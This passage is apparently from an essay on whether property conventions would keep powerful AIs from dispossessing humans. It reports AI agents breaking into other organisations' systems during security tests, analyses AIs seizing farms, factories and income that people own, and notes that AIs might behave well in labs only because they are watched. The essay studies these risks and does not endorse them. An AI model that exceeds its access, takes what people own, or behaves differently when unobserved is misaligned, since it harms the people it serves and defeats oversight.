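In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that people and AIs may lack the shared focal points that help human enemies limit a war. Human enemies can sometimes agree to spare cities and civilians, or to stop at a border, because both sides have these things and each expects the other to recognise them. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, so even if both sides wanted limits, they might find nothing to offer each other in exchange. Goldstein suggests giving AIs some territory so that they have more in common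 with people.

He is writing about limits on war between sides of roughly equal power. The problem seems less severe for ownership, since an AI and a person can hold shares in the same company and be listed in the same register. If AIs acquired ordinary property, as Assadi proposes, they and people would have a common way of telling who owned what. But possession settles disputes only if both sides agree on who the possessor is, and it would still be unclear who owned an AI's savings after it had made a thousand copies of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the idea of one individual AI quickly breaks down once someone copies it.

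A more serious difficulty is that possession might favour the AIs. In the future that Assadi describes, people live off their investments and AIs do the work. AIs would then run and physically control the farms, factories and power stations, while the human owners would have an entry in a register. The rule that biologists and experimenters have studied, yielding to the possessor, would leave these things with the AIs. People would need AIs to follow a different rule, under which whoever controls a thing gives its income to someone who could not take the thing back.

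People follow such a rule now, as when a manager runs a company for shareholders he has never met. But the police can stop a manager who keeps the profits for himself, while only other AIs could stop an AI that did the same, and most of them might be managing human property themselves.

### Restraint without a convention

A powerful AI could also have reasons to leave people something even without any rule of property. A rival might protect them. The AI might want to buy from them on credit, and they would refuse credit to a known robber. Or it might live off a share of what they produce, as a ruler lives off taxes.

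The farmer grows 100 units when he can keep them all, but only 10 if a robber succeeds nine times in ten, and the robber then gets 9. If the robber could bind himself to take exactly half of each crop, as in the last arrangement, the farmer would grow 50 and the robber would get 25. Both would be better off than with robbery, but after allowing for his effort, the farmer would gain only 12.5, compared with 50 if nobody took anything. The arrangement also gives the robber no reason to spare a farmer who grows nothing, so it would not protect people who had stopped working.

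### What present AIs can show

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The incidents show that agents will sometimes enter a system without permission, but they are weak evidence about conventions of ownership. The agents had no property of their own, so they did not risk losing a convention that protected them.

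The experiments with language models described earlier are more relevant in one respect, since they show that groups of AIs can form conventions and keep ones they inherited. But no player in those games possessed anything. Assadi says he finds the values of Claude, Anthropic's model, more sympathetic than the average person's. If he is right, that is a reason to expect kindness from AIs like Claude, but it has no bearing on his main argument, which is meant to work for AIs that do not care about people.

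A better test would let several AIs earn and keep goods over many rounds, and then add a player who produced nothing and could not resist. Experimenters could see whether an AI that robbed this player lost the trust of the others, and whether AIs held back more when they expected stronger ones to replace them. They could also let the AIs talk beforehand, to see how easily they agreed to leave the weak player out. But AIs in a laboratory might behave well because people were watching and could switch them off, a reason the AIs in Assadi's argument would not have.
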